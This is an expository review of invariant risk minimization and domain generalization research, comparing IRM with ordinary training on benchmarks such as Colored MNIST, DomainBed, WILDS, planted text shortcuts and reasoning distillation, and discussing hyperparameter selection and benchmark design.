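- The oracle rule picks the setting with the highest accuracy on examples from the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider this a valid way to benchmark, and they limited it to 20 queries with no early stopping.

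The table gives test accuracy in percent, with ERM first and IRM second.

| Selection rule | Colored MNIST | Average of the other six | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training validation | 52.0 / 51.8 | 69.5 / 68.4 | 67.0 / 66.0 |
| Leave-one-out | 34.2 / 36.3 | 68.7 / 67.3 | 63.8 / 62.9 |
| Oracle | 58.5 / 70.2 | 70.7 / 69.0 | 68.9 / 69.2 |

IRM's small lead over ERM under the oracle rule comes entirely from Colored MNIST. On the other six datasets taken together, IRM did worse than ERM under every rule. More than half of that gap comes from DomainNet, where IRM was about 5.5 points behind. No algorithm beat ERM's overall average by more than one point under any rule.

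Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspected that ERM did so well because they used a larger network (ResNet-50), strong data augmentation and careful tuning. They added that such techniques might also improve other methods, so the result does not refute earlier papers.

### What the average on Colored MNIST conceals

ERM's accuracy of 52% is close to chance because it averages results from three different test environments. The color agrees with the label 90%, 80% and 10% of the time in the three environments. When the test environment is one of the first two, the training data include the third, where the correlation is reversed. The two training correlations then nearly cancel in the pooled data, so color barely helps prediction and ERM can approach the 75% accuracy possible from the digit alone. When the third environment is the test, ERM learns to use the color and is right about 10% of the time.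 Accuracies of 75%, 75% and 10% average 53%, close to the reported figure.

*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports this pattern for its baseline algorithms, which did badly in the reversed environment and well in the other two. When the paper adds a fourth environment where the color agrees with the label 70% of the time, the worst-case accuracy stays far below the median, but it comes much closer if the color agrees only 20% of the time. With the reversed environment as the test, the first addition leaves the color agreeing with the label in 80% of the pooled training data, so it still predicts the label better than the digit does. The second lowers that agreement to 63%. An ordinary method can therefore stop relying on the color if its training data include an environment that contradicts it.

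### Choosing λ without test data

IRM's accuracy on Colored MNIST was 51.8% with training validation and 70.2% under the oracle rule. The 20 random settings evidently included good ones that training validation did not select.

More validation data from the same environments would not help, because color predicts the label better than the digit does in those environments. Validation on the training environments therefore favors a λ small enough that the model still uses color. The same problem arises with any feature that IRM ought to remove, because ERM would use the feature only if it improved predictions in training.

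Leave-one-out validation removes a training environment when IRM already has too few, although it seems to imitate the real task better. In the linear Gaussian model with equal variances, holding out one of d_e + 1 environments leaves only d_e, and IRM fails again. On Colored MNIST, it leaves a single training environment, where IRM and ERM have the same solution, so the comparison provides no information about λ.

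It can also favor networks that have learned very little. When the two training environments are the one with 80% agreement and the reversed one, a network that learns to use color in either will be wrong most of the time in the other, while a network that has learned nothing will be right half the time. This may explain the drop to about 35% in the table. Guessing in two environments and following the color in the third would give accuracies of 50%, 50% and 10%, which average 37%.

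Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that choosing hyperparameters is itself a learning problem, with its own assumptions about how the test data relate to the training data. They consider an algorithm incomplete without a rule for making that choice. IRM is incomplete by that standard, because its defining assumption that the correlation may reverse gives no way to recognize a good λ from data in which it hasn't reversed.

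Another possibility is to estimate accuracy in the new environment from its unlabeled data. *ODP Bench* (2025) compared how well the scores from such methods ranked models by true accuracy. Most methods worked well on artificially corrupted images but generally failed on natural shifts. Even a reliable method would need unlabeled data from the new environment, which IRM is supposed to do without.

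### Benchmarks on which the background helps

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz noticed that Colored MNIST differs from their other datasets, in which the environment changes what the images look like but probably not how an image relates to its label. For example, a cartoon of a dog and a photograph of a dog are both labeled "dog". This is close to covariate shift, under which ERM and IRM arrive at the same predictor given enough data. *OoD Bench* (2022) similarly distinguishes diversity shift, where new environments contain new kinds of input, from correlation shift, where a relation between a feature and the label changes. It gives Colored MNIST as an example of correlation shift.

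Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, turned this observation into a test for benchmarks. On many benchmarks, models with higher accuracy on data like the training data also have higher accuracy in the new environment, a pattern called accuracy on the line. If misleading correlations did much harm on these benchmarks, some models would use them to become more accurate on the training data and be less accurate in the new environment as a result. The paper derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to expose this reliance, and shows that accuracy on the line disappears when they hold. An earlier version of the argument, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, says that suitable shifts are those in which the non-causal correlations reverse or become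 sufficiently weak.

The Gaussian example with one animal feature and one background feature shows how weak "sufficiently" is. Let μ_e be 2 in training. The optimal invariant predictor is right 84.1% of the time everywhere. The accuracy of the predictor that also uses the background depends on μ_e in the new environment:

| μ_e in the new environment | Predictor with the background, accuracy (%) |
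|---|---|
| 2 (as in training) | 98.7 |
| 1 | 91.0 |
| 0.5 | 81.4 |
| −2 (reversed) | 9.0 |

The background predictor outperforms the invariant predictor until μ_e falls to about 0.62, less than a third of its training value. On a benchmark where the grass is half as informative as in training, ERM would therefore score higher than a perfect invariant predictor, and it would be the better choice for that environment. The benchmark would not show what happens if the correlation reverses.

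Salaudeen and colleagues audited the leading datasets and found accuracy on the line in most of them. *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, reports that the audit drew on DomainBed and on WILDS, a collection of ten real-world datasets that includes satellite images and tissue samples. The article contrasts these benchmarks with a known failure in medicine. A model trained to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays learned to look for chest tubes, which doctors insert after diagnosis, so it could miss the untreated patients who most need to be found. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, to obtain datasets in which correlations actually change.

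Averages can hide such changes even when a dataset contains them. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched the test sets of widely used benchmarks for subsets on which models that are more accurate on training-like data do worse. They found coherent subsets, some covering more than half of the test set. Such a search will always find a few examples by chance, so the subsets' size and coherence matter more than their existence.

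In the Gaussian example, suppose a tenth of the test photographs have the reversed background and the rest resemble the training data. The background predictor then classifies 89.7% of all the test photographs correctly, compared with 84.1% for the invariant predictor, even though the background predictor misclassifies 91% of the reversed photographs.

### Later comparisons and other weaknesses of the benchmarks

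WILDS included IRM among its methods, and it had no consistent advantage over ordinary training, according to Grunenwald and colleagues' summary of the results. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) compares nine methods for combined types of data, such as images with sound or text, on six datasets. In its review of earlier benchmarks, it attributes most of the gains reported before DomainBed to inconsistent evaluation. It also notes that even methods that excel on synthetic tasks still lost much of their accuracy on WILDS.

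Benchmark datasets still have few environments. According to *NICO++* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2023), researchers test on one environment at a time as a compromise, because their datasets have so few. The NICO++ dataset contains about 200,000 images and many more labeled environments than earlier datasets, but these may still be too few. Rosenfeld and colleagues' linear analysis requires more environments than background features, and nobody knows how many such features a photograph has.

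Another problem, according to *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024), is that DomainBed starts from networks already trained to classify a large collection of labeled images, which may resemble those in the supposedly unseen environment. The paper proposes pretraining without labels or training from scratch, and testing on several environments at once. For IRM, pretraining also makes it harder to tell what effect the penalty has, since the network has already learned features before the penalty is applied.

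Some evidence fits the predicted failure closely. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2022) separates a model's errors by cause and finds that many algorithms learn representations that are invariant across the training environments but not in unseen ones, as Theorem 5.1 predicts when environments are scarce. It also finds a second pattern, in which invariance increased in all environments but the representation of the unseen ones got worse, so stronger invariance did not bring higher accuracy. However, the paper studies methods that make the distribution of features the same across environments, a different requirement from IRM's.

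Kamath and colleagues' neural network experiments, described earlier, are still the more direct test of IRMv1 because they used data for which the exact solution is known.

### Are the features or the last layer at fault?

A network can fail in a new environment because it never learned the animal's shape, or because it learned the shape but gives the grass too much weight. Arjovsky and colleagues' method is meant to change the features. Rosenfeld and colleagues argue in *Domain-Adjusted Regression* that this is often unnecessary. Their experiment suggests that ERM already learns features good enough for the new environment, and that the hard part is finding a robust linear rule on top of them. Retraining only the last linear layer with a small amount of labeled data from the target environment gives excellent accuracy.

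The Gaussian example shows why this can work. The Bayes classifier for the training environment gives the animal feature a weight of 2 and the background feature a weight of 4. Only the background weight is wrong. Refitting both weights on data where the background is unrelated to the label gives 2 and 0, the weights of the optimal invariant predictor.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, applied this approach to Waterbirds by refitting the last layer of an ERM network on a small set of images in which the background did not predict the type of bird. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background reached 92.9%. This is far above the accuracy of the ordinary ERM network in Wang and colleagues' experiments and slightly above that of GroupDRO, but the comparison is rough because the training differed.

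This is good evidence that the features were present, but weaker evidence that anyone could have found the right weights from the training environments alone. Last-layer retraining relies on data in which the misleading correlation is absent or has its new value, and someone using IRM has no such data. The linear analysis applies directly to a last layer on fixed features, where the shortage of environments is as serious as before.

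Rosenfeld and colleagues' method, DARE, doesn't need labeled target data. It adjusts each environment's features separately to bring them into a common form, then fits one linear predictor to them all. The objective is convex, so training avoids the instability that affects IRM. DARE matched or exceeded earlier methods on features from fine-tuned networks. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) concerns a simpler adjustment, transforming features to be uncorrelated and have equal variance before fitting a linear classifier.

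### Planted shortcuts in text

Grunenwald and colleagues also trained only a last layer in the nine text comparisons described in the first section. Its input is the 768 numbers that DistilBERT, a small language model, computes for each text. ERM and IRMv1 therefore differ only in their objective. The book reviews and film plots have two classes each, and the news articles have four.

Each experiment had two training environments, which differed in the strength of the shortcut. The researchers created the shortcuts in three ways:

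- A word such as "moon" or "sun" depends on the label and appears before every common function word.
- The inserted word depends on a hidden variable that also influences the label.
- The researchers keep mostly texts that fit a pattern, such as long descriptions of romances and short ones of thrillers.

The largest gain on the reversed test was on film plots with inserted words that depended on the label, where accuracy rose from 14.7% with ERM to 72.8% with IRMv1.

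These results support the positive half of the linear theory. Each experiment has one main planted shortcut whose strength varies, so two environments can be enough. A linear layer with at most a few thousand weights also can't memorize 70,000 or more noisy examples, which avoids the failure caused by overfitting. Testing the negative half would require planting at least as many independent shortcuts as there are environments and varying their strengths separately.

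IRMv1 began dropping the shortcut when the environments differed only slightly, and did better as the difference grew. With no difference, it behaved like ERM. In the film-plot experiment, raising the label noise from 0% to 25% lowered ERM's accuracy from 51.6% to 7.5%, while IRMv1's rose from 68.5% to 73.8%. For news articles without label noise, ERM reached 80.7% and IRMv1 73.3%, so removing the shortcut brought no benefit. This fits Ahuja and colleagues' distinction, since the text of a news article comes close to determining its topic when the labels are uncorrupted. *Understanding Domain Generalization* shows that several domain-generalization methods resist label noise in theory, but finds no clear evidence that this makes them better than ERM in general.

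The choice of λ weakens the comparison. Grunenwald and colleagues picked λ = 100 by accuracy in the reversed environment, which is effectively the oracle rule. If they had gone by accuracy on data like the training data, they would have picked ERM in all nine cases. They also write that every IRM setting they tried consistently beat ERM, but in their table of search results, ERM is ahead of every IRM setting in all twelve cases with a hidden common cause. The table contradicts their main results, and they don't explain the discrepancy.

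Two further experiments use less artificial shortcuts. In the first, a model reads a short biography and predicts which of two professions the person has. One profession is mostly male in the data and the other is mostly female. The researchers resampled the data so that gender matched this pattern for 99% of the people in one training environment and 80% in the other. In the test, everyone belonged to the less common gender for their profession. The researchers also flipped 25% of the training labels to make gender a competitive cue. Averaged over ten pairs of professions, accuracy was 43.4% for ERM and 78.8% for IRMv1.

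| Pairs of professions | ERM (%) | IRMv1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Five similar pairs, such as physician and nurse | 28.3 | 72.3 |
| Five dissimilar pairs, such as rapper and nurse | 58.4 | 85.3 |

IRMv1 improved on ERM for every pair, but it still reached only 47.1% for attorneys and paralegals, the most similar pair. The weight λ was 1,000 here, ten times as large as before, which shows that the right value for one dataset is little help in choosing the value for another.

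In the second experiment, the researchers inserted actors' names into 5% of film reviews. They paired Morgan Freeman's name with positive reviews and Adam Sandler's with negative ones, every time in one training environment and 85% of the time in the other. They then tested on reviews with no inserted name, with a name that fit the label, and with a name that contradicted it.

| Test reviews | ERM (%) | IRMv1, λ = 100 (%) |
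|---|---|---|
| No inserted name | 75.9 | 71.6 |
| Fitting name | 87.0 | 72.6 |
| Contradicting name | 57.4 | 67.1 |
| All three together | 73.9 | 70.4 |

ERM has the better overall score, even though it depends far more on the names. At λ = 10, IRMv1 scored 74.5% overall, slightly above ERM, but removed only about a fifth of the dependence on names. At λ = 100, the penalty overcorrected for one of the actors. Adam Sandler's name made positive reviews 5.1 points easier to classify, while Morgan Freeman's made negative ones 14.8 points harder. Averaging these two effects makes the model look more invariant than it is.

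IRM's results are less favorable with natural environments. Grunenwald and colleagues cite 2021 work by Dranker, He and Belinkov on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. IRM helped little when the environments were different genres of text. It did better when the researchers built environments that differed in how common a known bias was, but this requires knowing in advance which shortcut to remove.

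### Reasoning models and reward models

In *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026) applied IRM to a larger language model, LLaMA-2-7B (about seven billion parameters), as one of eight baselines for their own method. In reasoning distillation, a small model learns from worked solutions written by a stronger one. The researchers had GPT-4.5 rewrite each problem for four subjects (mathematics, medicine, law and science) while keeping its logical structure, and the subjects served as environments. Filtering left 39,000 groups of four problems. They trained the model on 80% of the groups with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed.

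The table gives accuracy in percent on the parts of four benchmarks that differ from the training data. V-REx penalizes differences in loss between environments.

| Benchmark | ERM | IRM | V-REx | Cheng and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARB | 65.1 | 69.1 | 69.8 | 79.4 |
| LogiQA 2.0 | 61.2 | 64.3 | 64.9 | 74.8 |
| ReClor | 70.3 | 72.7 | 73.1 | 82.1 |
| MATH | 58.4 | 60.8 | 61.3 | 71.6 |

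IRM's average gain over ERM is 3.0 points, though the paper's text gives about 4 for IRM and V-REx. The paper's own method compares the four subjects' gradients for each model weight and shrinks the updates where those gradients disagree.

IRM's gain probably did not come from removing a shortcut. None of the tests reverses a known correlation, and IRM also raised accuracy by an average of 1.8 points on data like the training data. Dropping a useful but unstable cue should lower that accuracy, as it did in all nine of Grunenwald and colleagues' main comparisons. The penalty may instead have reduced overfitting in general.

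The table is poor evidence about IRM's advantage over well-implemented ordinary training. When Cheng and colleagues trained on all four subjects and averaged the gradients without their mask, the model scored 75.1% on ARB, 6 points above IRM and 10 above the ERM baseline. Averaging gradients over the subjects is essentially what ERM does. Other parts of their method may account for some of the difference, but the paper doesn't isolate them.

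The theory provides little assurance in this setting. Subjects as different as law and mathematics surely vary in more than four independent ways, so four environments would be too few to guarantee invariance even in the linear model, and a language model is far from linear.

Reward models, which score another model's answers during training, also learn shortcuts. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) studies reward models that should judge an answer from both an image and text but rely on the text alone. This shortcut works on data like the training data and fails elsewhere. The paper's algorithm raised average accuracy in six new settings from 68.1% to 78.5%. The algorithm reweights training examples, so this result doesn't test an invariance penalty.

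*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) bears more directly on how many environments a model needs, although it uses ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned two models that answer questions about images, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on sets containing different numbers of types of misleading correlation, then tested them on types not used in training. As the number of training types grew, both models became more accurate on the unseen types but less accurate on ordinary images. The paper suggests that the models may have learned a new shortcut, such as always discounting the obvious cue. That would be a milder form of the fake predictor's fault, because the rule would fit every variation in the training data without being the one the researchers wanted.
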